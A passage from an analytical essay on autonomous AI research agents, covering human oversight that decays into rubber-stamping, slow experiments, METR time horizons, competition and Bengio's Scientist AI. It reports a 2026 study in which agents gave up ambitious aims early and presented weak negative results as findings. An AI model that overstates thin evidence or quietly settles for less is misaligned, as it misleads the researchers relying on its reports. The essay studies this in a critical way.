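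Gwern doubts that such oversight would stay meaningful. People who rarely need to intervene lose the skill and end up approving everything. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, players increasingly lost because they made mistakes that the opposing program could exploit. Chess players could see this because every game has a clear result. In research without a verifier, a laboratory might not find out for years whether its reviewers were improving the experiments or only delaying them.

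### Slow results hold back agents too

An agent learns by acting, so slow experiments also restrict what it can learn. ADR needed 240 test results to determine whether to move one limit of one range. At one experiment a week, collecting them would take more than four and a half years. Running all 240 at once would take a week, but the learner could still adjust its approach only once a week.

Removing the human reviewer saves almost no time when experiments take weeks, and an agent gets little of the rapid practice that made AlphaGo strong. When experiments take minutes and a program can score them, the reviewer causes most of the delay and the agent can learn quickly. The pressure toward autonomy is therefore greatest where research already resembles a simulator, as in machine learning, mathematics and the smallest, fastest laboratory work. This is nearly the opposite of the original argument,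 that agents are needed because leaving the simulator is difficult.

An agent could get around this by learning to do research where trials are fast and then applying the skill where they are slow, much as OpenAI's robot hand trained in simulation and worked in the real world. It would then need little practice in the slow field. Whether this is possible depends on how well skill at automatically scored tasks carries over to research that nobody can score quickly.

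### From verifiable tasks to open-ended ones

AI systems are rapidly becoming able to complete longer tasks when the results are clear. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original results showed that the length of the tasks the best models could complete doubled every four months. At that rate, a model that can do a day's work now could do eight days' work in a year and about three months' work in two years. If the trend held for research, AI systems would soon be able to pursue a goal for months.

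The November 2026 update found that models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America notes, and choosing a new research direction has both problems.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Part of their evidence comes from an experiment that Kapoor and Narayanan helped to run.

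In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the language model, additional computing for experiments, and internet access. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one paper an overall score of two out of six and the other a score of one, both clear rejections.

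The agents did all the engineering without help. They understood the questions and proposed directions much like those the researchers had taken, but dismissed these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They finished with hours left and less than half of the language-model budget spent, although none of their own automated reviews had recommended accepting either paper. They mostly responded to faults identified in those reviews by adding caveats.

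Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew they were reading an AI system's work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different set of tools, and saw nearly all the same failures. Stronger models have come out since, so the result describes agents of mid-2026 and may already be too pessimistic.

The failures are informative because the conditions were so favourable. The experiments ran on computers, people had supplied the question, and the agents only had to pursue it for six days. The agents could think of reasonable experiments and carry them out, but they were bad at judging what evidence would settle the question and at recognizing that an approach had failed. Those are the skills that matter most when each experiment takes a month.

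### What competition rewards

Companies may build autonomous agents whether or not science needs them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, points out that AI laboratories are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. This forecast about the industry has held up well, and so has Gwern's.

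Bengio has adapted to the same demand. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, describes "the world wants agents" as the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI until recently. Bengio now believes developers can turn the honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. In LawZero's design, separate code that people can inspect would handle any pursuit of goals. The two sides therefore now disagree less about whether to build agents and more about whether the goals should be in readable code or hidden in a trained network. Critics also worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter, because the leading systems are advancing so fast and cost so much to match.

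In science, the reward for autonomy depends on what limits the speed of the work. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, one for discovery and nine for testing in patients. An agent that made discovery ten times as fast would shorten the total to 9.1 years. A company would pay well for those eleven months, but the gain would not be enough to put slower competitors out of business. Kapoor and colleagues agree that clinical trials are a bottleneck, but they object to ending the discussion there and ask whether computer-based testing and better regulation could make trials faster. If testing took four years instead of nine, the same agent would cut the total from 5 years to 4.1, or by 18% instead of 9%. Reforming trials would therefore strengthen the case for faster discovery, whether or not it came from autonomous agents.

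Even enthusiasts for AI-driven science rarely propose letting AI choose the research questions. In their survey *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) regard AI-driven discovery as a new paradigm for science. They expect AI to do the large-scale exploration and execution, while people remain central to framing problems, judging results and taking responsibility for them. Similarly, He and colleagues would have people set the question and judge the result, with the agent running only the loop in between. Zitnik and colleagues would have scientists choose the experiments too.

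Competition may lead laboratories to ignore that division. A laboratory that lets an agent run its ten-minute experiments unsupervised will see the benefit within a day. One that lets an agent choose its research questions will save on salaries immediately, but if the questions are bad, it may not find out for years.
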